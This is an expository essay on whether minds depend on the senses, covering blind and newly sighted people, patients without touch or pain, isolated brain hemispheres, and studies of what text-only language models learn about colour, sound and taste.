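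Brain damage provides evidence unavailable from scans of healthy people. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection* refers to patients who lost their knowledge of the colours of things after damage that included visual areas on the underside of the brain. The two-code theory has difficulty explaining this, because such patients might be expected to remember from language that roses are red. But the damage extended beyond visual areas, so the patients may have lost more than one store of knowledge, or the connection between them.

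A 2025 study of this connection tested 33 stroke patients and 35 people without strokes on matching objects to their usual colours. Scimex's *Language shapes how visual knowledge is stored in the brain* reports that stronger connections between language and visual regions were associated with clearer colour knowledge in the visual cortex and better matching. So the two codes may not be independent in human adults, and words may help organise what people learn by looking.

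Monkeys can have visual knowledge of colour without words. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, studied macaques using fMRI and eye tracking. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *How Do Macaque Brains Represent Object Color Knowledge?* (2024), the animals knew the usual colours of objects and, like humans, stored this knowledge in brain areas that process colour. A macaque would have only the sensory code and a person born blind only the linguistic one, so neither code is necessary for knowing something about objects' colours.

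Brain activity can also look similar in blind and sighted people even if it represents different information. The region that responds to "sparkle" might represent what blind people learned from sentences but what sighted people learned from seeing. Hauptman and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out, though they see no positive evidence for it. No scan has shown what it is like to see red, or whether a blind person has any similar experience.

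### Molyneux's question

Studying blind people who gain sight is a more direct way to find out what sight adds. The Irish scientist William Molyneux, whose wife was blind, sent Locke a question about such a case, and Locke printed it in the 1694 edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Molyneux imagined a man born blind who has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch and then gains his sight. If the man sees the two in front of him, can he say which is which before he touches them?

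Molyneux thought not, and Locke agreed. They reasoned that the man knows how a corner feels but has not yet learned how one looks. Leibniz disagreed, because he thought touch and sight give people different images but the same geometry. He argued that if the man were told one object was a cube and the other a sphere, he could work out which was which, because a cube has eight corners and a sphere has no point that stands out from the rest.

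If Leibniz is right, a blind person who knows shapes by touch already knows most of what sight would tell her about them. If Locke is right, then however well she knows shapes by touch, she would still have to learn how the shapes she sees match the ones she feels.

Pawan Sinha, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later set up Project Prakash, which finds blind children in India whose sight can be restored by surgery. *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2011) reports tests on five of its patients, aged 8 to 17, within about two days of surgery. Four had been born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Before surgery, they could tell light from dark and, at best, the direction of a bright light.

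The researchers used pairs of large, simple shapes that resembled toy building blocks. Each child examined one shape and then had to pick it out from two. The children were right 98 per cent of the time when they used touch for both steps, and 92 per cent when they used sight for both. When they felt the first shape and then had to find it by sight, they scored 58 per cent, not reliably better than guessing. Three of them took the test again later and scored around 80 per cent or more. One of the three improved this much in only five days, with no special training.

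The result favours Locke, but the philosopher John Schwenkler raised the serious objection that the children may not have seen the blocks as solid shapes. They could match one view of a block with another just by noticing that two blotches had similar outlines. But to match a felt block with a seen one, they had to see how its surfaces lay in depth, which is very hard for someone who began seeing two days ago. On this account, the children failed because they could not yet see solid shapes, an ability assumed in Molyneux's question, and not because seen and felt shapes are unrelated. Schwenkler suggested letting the children move around the objects, or using flat raised shapes that require no depth perception.

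The children's rapid improvement could come from learning, within five days, which looks go with which feels, or simply from getting better at seeing. The results suggest that people do not recognise by sight the shapes they know by touch as soon as their eyes begin to work, but that a few days of ordinary life can be enough to change this. Five days would be a very short time to learn arbitrary pairings of look and feel, so what newly sighted children know from touch probably helps them a good deal in learning to recognise shapes by sight.

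### What newly sighted people learn

Much of what newly sighted people have to learn is how to divide what they see into objects. Ostrovsky, Meyers and colleagues (2009), in *Visual parsing after recovery from blindness*, found that three patients saw overlapping shapes as many separate pieces and counted patches of shadow or colour as objects. When the shapes moved, the patients could tell which parts belonged together, and after some months they recognised objects in still pictures too. They seem to have learned from movement where one object ends and another begins.

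Some visual responses appear soon after sight is restored. Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues (2015), in *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset*, showed newly sighted children two equal lines lying across a pair of converging ones, like sleepers on a railway track. Soon after surgery, nine children saw the upper line as longer, as most people do. A common explanation of this illusion is that people learn to read converging lines as depth over years of looking at roads and rooms. These children had not had those years, so their visual systems must have been ready to respond in this way without them.

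Vogelsang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, found that Prakash children were much worse at recognising things in black-and-white pictures than in colour ones, while children who had always seen did well with both. The researchers think that newborns have to learn from differences in brightness because their colour vision is poor. Children who first see at ten have good colour vision from the start and may learn to depend on colour too heavily.

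Some visual abilities never become fully normal after sight is restored. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001), in *Early visual experience and face processing*, tested people who had cataracts removed at two to six months of age. At least nine years later, they still had trouble telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the eyes and mouth. Other parts of vision seem to develop well despite early blindness. ScienceBlog describes a study of people who had also lacked early vision. Low-level areas of their visual cortex processed fine detail poorly, but activity in higher areas grouped faces, bodies, houses, tools and words in the usual way.

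The newly sighted therefore gain real abilities, such as recognising a person or a cup from across a room. But they already knew what people and cups were, and the children in these studies had a language, families and years of memories before they learned to see.

### The man who gained sight at fifty-two

In *Recovery from Early Blindness* (1963), the psychologists Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace described how gaining sight affected one man's life. S.B., as they called him, was born in 1906 and lost nearly all his sight at about ten months. He repaired boots, made things in his garden shed, and went cycling with a friend's hand on his shoulder. He had always hoped to see. In the winter of 1958 to 1959 he received new corneas, and Gregory and Wallace first met him about seven weeks after the first operation.

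He could already tell the time from a large wall clock, because for years he had felt the hands of a watch that had no glass. He could also read capital letters by sight, but not small ones. At his school for the blind he had learned only the capitals by touch, from raised letters. This suggests that he could quickly recognize by sight what he had learned by touch, as Leibniz would have expected. But he had been seeing for several weeks by then, so his case doesn't clearly answer Molyneux's question.

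He judged unfamiliar distances poorly. He thought he could lower himself by his hands to the ground from a hospital window well over thirty feet up. When Gregory and Wallace took him to the Science Museum in London to see a lathe, a tool he had long wanted to use, he understood little of what he saw through the glass. An attendant let him touch it, and he ran his hands over it with his eyes shut. Then he stood back, opened his eyes and said that now he had felt it, he could see it.

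Before the operation he had crossed busy roads alone with confidence, but now the traffic frightened him. He found the world drab, and flaking paint and other blemishes upset him. He often sat in the dark in the evenings. Gregory and Wallace thought that he had lost his pride in managing without sight, because the things he did that were impressive when he was blind seemed ordinary or clumsy now that he could see. He became depressed and died in August 1960, less than two years after he began to see.

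The evidence that sight made him a different person is weak. Gregory and Wallace did not know him before his operation, so they relied on what he and others told them about his earlier character. His health, age and disappointed hopes may all have contributed to his unhappiness. Much of his character also seems to have stayed the same, including his love of tools and his habit of finding things out with his hands.

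Michael May lost his sight in an accident at three and regained some in one eye in his forties. Fine, Wade and colleagues (2003), in *Long-term deprivation affects visual perception and cortex*, found that he was good at seeing movement but poor at recognising faces and solid objects. He was an expert skier, but at first he found skiing with his eyes open so alarming that he preferred to shut them. Unlike S.B., he did not become depressed, and he went on skiing and running his business.

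Two cases can't show how people usually respond to gaining sight, and May had seen for three years as a child. But the two cases count against the idea that sight has one fixed effect on personality. Both men gained a new way of knowing about things they mostly knew already, and some ability to recognise things at a distance. S.B. also lost the way of life in which he had been competent, and losing that for any reason would make many people unhappy.

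## People who have lost or never had bodily sensation

The blind and deaf people discussed so far could all feel their own bodies, so a defender of the constitutive claim can still argue that a mind needs bodily sensation.

### The body as the basis of the self

The neurologist Antonio Damasio is the best-known defender of this idea. He thinks the self begins with the brain's continuous record of the body's condition, which people experience as hunger, thirst, pain or well-being. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* calls such feelings the "inaugural" events of consciousness, because through them a creature learns that it exists and whether it is doing well. Damasio counts the body's chemistry, as well as nerve activity, as part of a feeling. According to *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of one of his books, he expects theories of consciousness based only on the nervous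 system to fail.

In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms writes that "the experiencing subject is constituted by affect", meaning feeling. He argues that it makes sense to ask why the brain doesn't process sights without experience, but not why it doesn't have feelings without experience. This is true, but only because nobody would call an unfelt state a feeling. The body regulates its blood pressure without anyone noticing, so we can still ask why some regulation is felt and some isn't.

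In *Being You* (2021), the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes the brain as constantly predicting the signals it receives. He thinks its most basic predictions concern the inside of the body, since an animal that can't keep its temperature, oxygen and blood sugar within limits will die. On his account, emotions and the sense of being a self are how we experience these predictions.

Seth's theory doesn't require a mind to receive bodily signals at every moment, because a brain might go on predicting after the signals stopped. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), which he wrote with Bayne and Massimini, takes seriously the possibility that a brain with no connection to a body could be conscious. Damasio's theory is similarly flexible, since he thinks the brain can simulate a bodily state that the body isn't in. This makes both theories harder to refute with cases of lost sensation.

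Both theories also concern the inner body more than the limbs. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, which sets out an account like Damasio's, groups the sense of one's own movements with perceptions of the outside world rather than with the basic feelings. Studying someone who can't feel his arms and legs is therefore a poor test of Damasio's and Seth's theories, though it is a good test of the everyday idea that a self needs to feel its limbs.

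### Ian Waterman

Ian Waterman lost his sense of touch and limb position below the neck at nineteen. An infection probably led his immune system to damage the thick nerve fibres that carry these signals, according to *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control* (Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues, 2021). He could still feel temperature and pain, and the nerves to his muscles still worked, but at first he could not control his movements. *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* mentions later tests suggesting that his sense of pain is impaired too.

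Over months of rehabilitation, Waterman learned to move again by watching his limbs and planning each action. Jonathan Cole, a doctor who has studied him since the mid-1980s, recalls in OUPblog's *Movement without touch* that he could hardly believe Waterman's account of his condition, because Waterman had walked to the clinic and was sitting calmly as they talked. Waterman has to concentrate even to sit. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that he goes to bed when he has a head cold, because he can't move if he can't think.

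A woman known as GL lost the same kind of fibres at thirty-one, from about the mouth down. She never walked unaided again. According to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, she gave up trying because it took so much effort. She and Waterman also performed differently in the laboratory when tracing shapes they could see only in a mirror. Most people find this hard, partly because what they see conflicts with what they feel their hand doing. GL traced a six-pointed star quickly on her first attempt. Waterman traced smooth shapes faster than people with ordinary feeling did, but corners slowed him down as they slowed everyone else.

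Waterman worked for a living after his illness and has taken part in experiments for more than thirty years. His case is clear evidence that a mind can keep working without touch or position sense in most of the body, though sitting upright takes some of the attention that other people can give to conversation. But he had nineteen years of ordinary sensation before his illness, so his case can't show whether a mind could develop without it.

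### Born without touch or without pain

Some people have never had normal touch or a normal sense of limb position because they lack a working copy of PIEZO2, a gene for a channel in nerve endings that responds to pressure and stretching. *Genetic exploration of roles of acid‐sensing ion channel subtypes in neurosensory mechanotransduction* summarises a 2016 study in which Chesler and colleagues examined two such patients, aged nine and nineteen, and found that they lacked fine touch and had a severely impaired sense of limb position. With their eyes covered, they staggered when they walked and couldn't tell which way the researchers had moved their joints. They could still feel pain, itching and temperature, and their cognitive abilities were similar to those of other people their age.

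*Expanding the Clinical Spectrum of PIEZO2 Duplications* notes that PIEZO2 is also active in the bladder and lungs and contributes to sensing inside the body, so these patients may also have lacked some inner sensations. Losing PIEZO2 can also cause a curved spine, wasted leg muscles and trouble breathing at birth. Growing up with these problems would affect most people's lives, regardless of what they could feel.

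Children who have never felt pain evidently still have minds, even though pain may seem a better candidate for something a self needs, because it makes people care what happens to their bodies. In 2006 Cox and colleagues described such children from three families in northern Pakistan, who could feel touch, warmth and pressure. But they lacked the protection that pain gives. The first child the researchers heard of was a boy who put knives through his arms as a street performer and died before he was fourteen, after jumping off a roof.

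It is easy to overstate what such cases show about intelligence. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* says that a diagnosis requires proof that a conscious person "of normal intellectual ability" feels no pain. If doctors apply that standard, diagnosed patients have normal intelligence partly because they were selected for it. The overview also reports that hyperactivity and impulsivity are common in children whose insensitivity comes from faults in the NTRK1 gene. A child who never feels pain might well learn less caution, but the gene is also active in the brain, so the missing pain may not be the cause.

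### Kim

A woman whom researchers call Kim has never felt touch, temperature, pain or the position of her limbs. The loss affects her face as well as the rest of her body, and Miall and colleagues know of no other living person with such a complete loss from birth. Doctors documented the missing nerve fibres with biopsies and electrical tests before she was three, and later tests confirmed the loss. She can't stand or walk without help.

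Even so, *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* reports that Kim has above-average intelligence, gets on normally with a variety of people, and recognises emotions in herself and others. She is anxious, but mostly about real dangers of her condition, which include being burned without feeling it. She also seems able to make some movements without the constant attention that Waterman needs, perhaps because she has guided them by sight since infancy.

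Kim's attachment to her family is more surprising. *Social touch and human development* (Cascio, Moore and McGlone, 2018) describes touch as a powerful influence on attachment and on how children learn to manage their emotions. Kim could not feel her parents hold her. The researchers think she took in their affection through their gaze, voices and the way they moved her. If this is right, touch is not the only way for a baby to learn that someone loves her.

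Kim also understands words for touch. UChicago News' *Learning about sensation without experiencing it* reports that she can use tactile language and metaphors without ever having had the sensations. Strong concept empiricism would instead predict that words like "rough" and "smooth" mean little to her. Her knowledge resembles what adults born blind know about colour, and it raises a similar doubt about whether she knows what roughness feels like.

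If the description of Kim is accurate, touch, pain, temperature and limb position are neither parts of every mind nor enabling conditions for one, even taken together. How the loss shaped her is harder to know, because nobody can say what she would have been like without it.

She may still feel her inner organs. The evidence for her condition concerns the nerves of the skin, muscles and joints, but the brain gets much of its information about the heart, lungs and gut through the vagus nerve. Her case therefore gives no reason to think that she has never felt hungry or short of breath, the kinds of feelings that matter most to Damasio.

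### Emotion with less feedback from the body

William James argued that emotions are feelings of bodily change. If so, people should feel them less strongly when less information from the body reaches the brain. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann asked 25 men with spinal injuries to compare their emotions before and after injury. Those injured highest on the spine, who could feel least of their bodies, reported the largest loss of anger and fear. One said he could still shout and swear, but his anger had no heat in it. However, the men were relying on memories from years earlier, and many said they now cried more easily. In 1988 Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher found that many people with spinal injuries felt emotions as strongly as before, or more strongly.

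In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating degenerate, so a frightening event produces less bodily change for the brain to register. In 2001 Critchley and colleagues found that patients with the condition reported slightly weaker emotional feelings. But in 2004 Heims and colleagues found that, on a range of tests, patients recognised emotions, understood social situations and made decisions under risk about as well as other people. Bodily feedback may therefore make some emotions more intense, but people can evidently be afraid without a racing heart. However, most of these patients had decades of normal feedback before they became ill, and could have learned from it what to feel and when.

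Locked-in syndrome mainly affects movement, and many patients can still feel their bodies. It typically follows a brainstem stroke and leaves a person able to blink and move the eyes up and down, but little else. Some patients lose even their eye movements, and Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think that they remain conscious. This counts against any theory that thinking requires a continuing ability to move, but not against the enactivist view that a person must have learned to perceive by moving.

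In 2011 Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Of the 65 who gave usable answers about quality of life, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. The happier ones had generally been locked in for longer. Many members didn't reply, and those who did needed help to answer, so the true proportion of happy people could be lower. Damasio had suggested that locked-in patients are calmer than expected because their bodies can't act out their fear. The survey results fit this explanation no better than the simpler one that people get used to their condition.

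### Cutting down the input

In the early 1950s, the McGill University psychologists Bexton, Heron and Scott reduced sensation in healthy people. They paid 22 male students twenty dollars a day to lie on a bed in a small, lighted room. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs limited touch, and the hum of equipment masked other sounds. Most students gave up after two or three days. They found it hard to concentrate, did worse on some tests, and saw things that weren't there, from simple patterns to a procession of squirrels carrying sacks.

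These results do not clearly show that a mind starts to break down without stimulation, because expectation probably caused part of the effect at McGill. In 1964 Orne and Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary room after giving them a release form to sign and a "panic button". Many of them reported the same sort of disturbance, although nobody had deprived them of anything. The McGill students also had less stimulation without losing sensory access, since they could feel the bed, their breathing and their hunger, and they got up for meals.

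Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, can take away all movement and most sensation within days. Bayne and colleagues describe cases so severe that they look like brain death, even though electrical recordings from the brain show patterns of wakefulness or only mild slowing. Many patients have vivid dreams and hallucinations. Those who recover are often confused about what happened, but some remember being intensely conscious while completely paralysed.

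Bayne and colleagues also mention a conscious patient who had lost sight, hearing, touch and all movement at once. They know of no case in which every sensory pathway was cut but the nerves for movement were spared, which might have allowed the patient to describe the experience. The patients who came closest to losing all sensory input could report nothing until they recovered, and all of them had working senses before they fell ill.

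### Brain tissue cut off by surgery

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children with a hemispherotomy, which disconnects the diseased half of the brain but leaves it in place with its blood supply. The other half still supports an ordinary conscious life, and the child can go on talking and playing. Bayne and colleagues ask whether the disconnected half could also be conscious, as an "island of awareness" that receives nothing from the body or the world and can't show any outward sign of consciousness.

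They also consider a whole brain outside the body. In one experiment, researchers restored some cell functions in pigs' brains up to four hours after death, but used a solution that suppressed nerve activity and saw no organised activity across the brain. If such a brain ever became conscious, it would show that consciousness does not require current sensing, though the animal's past sensing might still have been necessary.

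The best evidence so far about the human case comes from *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), by Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini. The researchers compared recordings of electrical brain activity in ten awake children before surgery and between about six months and three years afterwards. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large rear part of one in the other three.

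One of the measures was how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. As an approximation, power P depends on frequency f like this:

P(f) ∝ fᵇ

The exponent b is normally negative. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter if b is −2 and to an eighth if b is −3. Slow waves dominate more as b becomes more negative, which typically happens in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

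After surgery, b became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The researchers compared these values with recordings from 44 healthy children who were awake or napping. Values in the isolated cortex matched those of moderate to deep sleep, while values in the connected half of the brain matched those of wakefulness. The isolated cortex had been in this sleep-like state for months or years.

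The researchers cautiously conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced, but slow waves do not prove this. People woken from what is often called non-dreaming sleep sometimes report dreams. In the three studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, people reported no experience at all after only 22 to 50 per cent of such awakenings. People with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome also have large slow waves while they are awake and conscious.

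Brain scans are more ambiguous. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied the default-mode network, a set of regions that are active together when people daydream or remember. In eight isolated hemispheres with little enough damage to analyse, activity in these regions still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people. The isolated hemispheres had largely lost another normal pattern, in which other regions become less active as this network becomes more active. Bauer and colleagues regard the network's activity as necessary for consciousness but not proof of it. Colombo and colleagues point out that it can persist in coma, deep sleep and anaesthesia, so the electrical recordings are probably the better guide.

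Even if the isolated cortex is completely unconscious, the lack of sensation may not be the reason. The operation also cuts the cortex off from the thalamus and brainstem, deep structures that keep it awake. The connected half of the brain lost its links to the other half but kept its links to these structures, and it showed no significant slowing. This suggests that the slow waves result more from losing signals from the thalamus and brainstem than from losing exchange with other cortex. Some of those signals keep the cortex active without carrying any information about the body or the world.

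Bayne and colleagues ask whether these deep structures merely cause the cortex to become conscious or are part of the physical basis of consciousness. If they only cause it, electrical or chemical stimulation might replace them, and a researcher might then wake the isolated cortex without giving it any senses. If the cortex showed the complex activity typical of consciousness, that would be good evidence that a mind can continue without current sensation. No one has done this, and it would be cruel to wake a mind that had no way to ask for help.

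### The case nobody has observed

Each of these cases spares something that a defender of the body could point to.

| Case | What is missing | Since when | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Waterman | Touch and limb position below the neck | Age nineteen | The face, temperature, some pain, the inner organs |
| People without working PIEZO2 | Fine touch and limb position; perhaps some inner sensations | Birth | Pain, itching and temperature |
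| People born unable to feel pain | Pain | Birth | Usually touch, warmth and limb position |
| Kim | Touch, pain, temperature and limb position | Birth | Sight and hearing; probably the inner organs |
| Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome | Movement and most sensation, often temporarily | The illness | Some nerve signals; earlier experience |
| Isolated hemisphere | Nearly all signals in and out | Surgery | The blood supply; smell in some cases; earlier experience |

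Of these cases, Kim lacked the most sensation from birth, and the isolated hemispheres lost the most overall. Like separate cases of blindness and deafness, the two can't be combined into evidence about a person who has never felt anything. They therefore don't refute the some-sense version of the constitutive claim, or the narrower claim that a mind needs at least some bodily sensation.

The narrower claim would be difficult to test even in someone born without any sensory nerves. Some brain cells respond directly to carbon dioxide, sugar and hormones in the blood, so the brain would still receive information about the body. Damasio includes the body's chemistry in feeling, so for him this might be enough for a basic self. Removing that information as well would disrupt breathing and other vital functions, and if a baby died as a result, its death would not show whether thinking requires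 feeling.

Cerebral organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, avoid part of this problem because they have never had a body. Some produce electrical waves resembling those of premature babies. But the tests for consciousness that Bayne and colleagues discuss rely on comparisons with people who can report their experiences, at least afterwards, and they may not work on tissue that developed so differently. An organoid that showed no sign of consciousness might also be too small or simple to think even if it had senses.

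## What language models learn about the senses from text

People born blind learn about colour largely from what others say, but they can also hear, touch things and reason from their own experience. Their knowledge therefore can't show how much of the visible world words alone convey. A text-only model (a language model trained on and given only text) is a closer test, because it learns by predicting words and has no eyes, ears or skin. If its answers about which colours are alike match people's, the information must be available in what people write.

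Such a model also learns from far more text than any person does. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3. A model's success can therefore show that language carries some information about the senses, but not that a person could learn it in the same way.

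### From words to numbers

A computer can represent a word by the words that appear near it. Suppose a program counts how often four words occur near "fire" and near "snow" in a small collection of stories. The counts in this table are invented.

| Word | Times near "fire" | Times near "snow" |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 6 | 1 |
| cold | 2 | 4 |
| red | 12 | 5 |
| blue | 5 | 12 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that gives the word a position on a map. Subtracting "cold" from "hot" gives (4, −3), which is the direction from "cold" to "hot". To find out how far a colour points in that direction, the program calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

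cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of a₁² + a₂². The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For "red" it is (4 × 12 − 3 × 5) / (5 × 13), or 0.51. For "blue" it is (4 × 5 − 3 × 12) / (5 × 13), or −0.25. So the program rates red as hot and blue as cold, although it never checked whether "red" occurs near "hot".

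Real word vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, and programs learn them by predicting neighbouring words rather than just counting those words. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) used vectors of 300 numbers to predict colour ratings that Saysani and colleagues had collected from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people. Participants had rated nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, calm to angry and unripe to ripe. The vectors predicted both groups' ratings. When a colour's position on a scale, as calculated from the vectors, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), the sighted ratings rose by 0.68 standard deviations and the blind ratings by 0.46. The blind participants also agreed less with one another than the sighted participants did.

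Vectors made from fiction predicted the ratings best, and vectors made from transcribed speech, mostly news and talk radio, did worst. This makes sense, since novels describe characters as green with jealousy or red with anger. But among the 100 students the researchers tested, those who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to the fiction vectors. Perhaps students at one university share too much culture for their reading to make a visible difference.

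To find out where the associations came from, the researchers deleted sentences from the fiction and retrained the vectors. Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the adjectives made no measurable difference. They then asked another group of students to name things that fit a colour and an adjective, such as something both red and fast. The more common answers came to only 242 words, but deleting the sentences that contained them made the associations much weaker. Some of that drop may come from having less text to learn from.

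*Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) concludes that the vectors learn these associations from indirect links, such as the one between "red" and "hot" through "fire" in the table. The fiction vectors also predicted people's associations better than OpenAI's far larger GPT-4 did. So when a large model fails to match people's answers about the senses, the missing information may still be in the text.

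### Pitch, colour and taste

Early studies of language models mostly looked at how they represent words internally. According to Chalmers, work by Abdou and colleagues (2021) and by Patel and Pavlick (2022) suggested that models trained only on text arrange colours and spatial directions in nearly the same way as models that also learn from images. Ellie Pavlick argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that if researchers can measure no difference between the two kinds of model, there is little basis for saying that a connection to the senses matters to those concepts. This is reasonable for the relations between colours, but even an identical arrangement may not determine what any of the colours looks like.

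Newer models can answer questions, so researchers can give them the same tasks as people. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar pairs of sounds, colours or tastes are. They described each item in text, using details such as a note's frequency or a colour's six-character web code. They then averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with people's ratings.

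| What the model compared | Sense | Correlation with people's ratings | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Hearing | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | Hearing | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | Sight | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Hearing | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre (the character of a sound) | Hearing | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The "six modalities" cover only three senses, since four of them are aspects of hearing. The result for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group agreed at only 0.63. The ratings for pitch and consonants were new, so they can't have been in the models' training data.

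Notes an octave apart, with one frequency double the other, sound especially alike to Western listeners, and the models also rated them as especially similar. To check whether the models were relying on tables of standard musical notes, the researchers shifted each frequency slightly so that it matched no note. GPT-4's ratings still correlated with people's at 0.95. But a deaf person who had read a book on music theory could also work out that 440 and 880 Hz are an octave apart, and GPT-4 gave the octave as its reason in 10 of 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other.

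The colour codes raise a similar worry, because a model could calculate how close two codes are without having learned anything about the colours. When the researchers replaced the codes with ordinary colour names, the correlation fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. It was still 0.53 when they replaced each colour with words that people associate with it. So arithmetic on the codes may help a little, but it isn't necessary.

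Naming colours was harder. GPT-4 and human volunteers named 330 colours from a list of 15 names. GPT-4 chose turquoise as the main name for 46 of the colours, while people chose it for only 15. But GPT-4 reproduced some of the differences in how English and Russian divide blues and purples, even though the colour codes were the same in both languages.

### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

In a broader test, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words on 18 scales, using the same instructions as human volunteers. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant a word is or how easy its meaning is to picture. The other eleven covered how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's inner state, or through actions with each of five parts of the body.

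| Scale | GPT-3.5's correlation with people | GPT-4's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the seven general scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the eleven sensory and movement scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Pleasantness | Above 0.90 | Above 0.90 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

These figures come from the 2023 preprint of a paper later published in a journal. The shortfall is narrower than the medians suggest, because people also disagree with one another. For touch, taste, sight, the body's inner state, and actions with the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed among themselves. It did worse for hearing, smell and most movements. The human ratings were public before GPT-4 came out, so some may have been in its training text.

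Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, regard such comparisons as a powerful way to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts. But a model could score poorly for reasons other than lacking senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improved models' performance. The ratings convey something of people's experience, but only as numbers attached to words. Since the models improved this much without gaining a sense, their poor scores may partly come from how they use what they have already learned.

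More recent models still differ from people on some tasks of this kind. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models, including some of the most advanced, by repeating two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept. For abstract words, people mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The paper found a large and consistent gap between people and models in how they tie abstract concepts to such experience. However, it also found structure related to these kinds of experience inside Google's Gemma models, so a model may represent more about sensation than its lists of properties show.

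### Colour metaphors

*Statistical or Embodied?* (2025) reports surveys in which people with ordinary colour vision, colourblind people, painters and a GPT model matched colours to words with no established colour, including abstract words and made-up ones such as "gricker". Stanford (2025) identifies the model as GPT-3.5 and says that about 20 to 40 per cent of people chose the same colour for any given word. Colourblind people's choices were very similar to those of people with ordinary colour vision.

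GPT-3.5 answered consistently, but its answers differed considerably from people's. For example, it overwhelmingly matched "gricker" with green, and it linked "math" with blue more strongly than people did. The consistency is not very informative, because running one model many times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking many people.

ChatGPT had more trouble explaining metaphors. McNulty (2025), in *Can ChatGPT actually "see" red?*, contrasts "a very pink party", which ChatGPT handled fairly well, with the stranger remark that a meeting made someone burgundy. ChatGPT often failed to explain new metaphors coherently or to reverse its own colour associations when asked. Painters were more likely than any other group to understand new metaphors by drawing on their experience of colour.

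The researchers think that working with colour may help people reason about it. This is plausible, but painters also read and talk about colour more than most people, and may have taken up painting because they were already interested in colour. The agreement between colourblind people and others doesn't separate the effects of language from those of sight either, because colourblind people usually see many colours. A comparison with people born blind would have been more informative. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2025, so its poor explanations may reflect weak reasoning more than a limit on what text can teach.

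### The colours of a fairy-tale book

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked people born blind, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. The artefacts formed 30 pairs of similarly shaped objects. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job but was irrelevant or distracting in the other. For example, they paired a fairy-tale book with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with mild painkillers.

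The participants were 19 blind and 59 sighted adults. The researchers split the sighted participants into a group of 19 and a reference group of 40, and compared each person's estimates with the reference group's average. The correlation averaged 0.72 for the sighted participants and 0.59 for the blind ones. GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of individual blind and sighted participants at about 0.50 on average.

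Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all estimated that objects were more colourful when their makers had a reason to use many colours, and the difference was about the same size for all three. A separate group of sighted people had rated how much having many colours helps each object do its job. These ratings correlated with the sighted participants' estimates at 0.84 and with the blind participants' at 0.82. The blind participants could therefore have worked out how colourful an object is by considering what its maker wanted. Their explanations support this. One said that fairy-tale books are usually for children and that colours catch a child's attention, whereas a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful.

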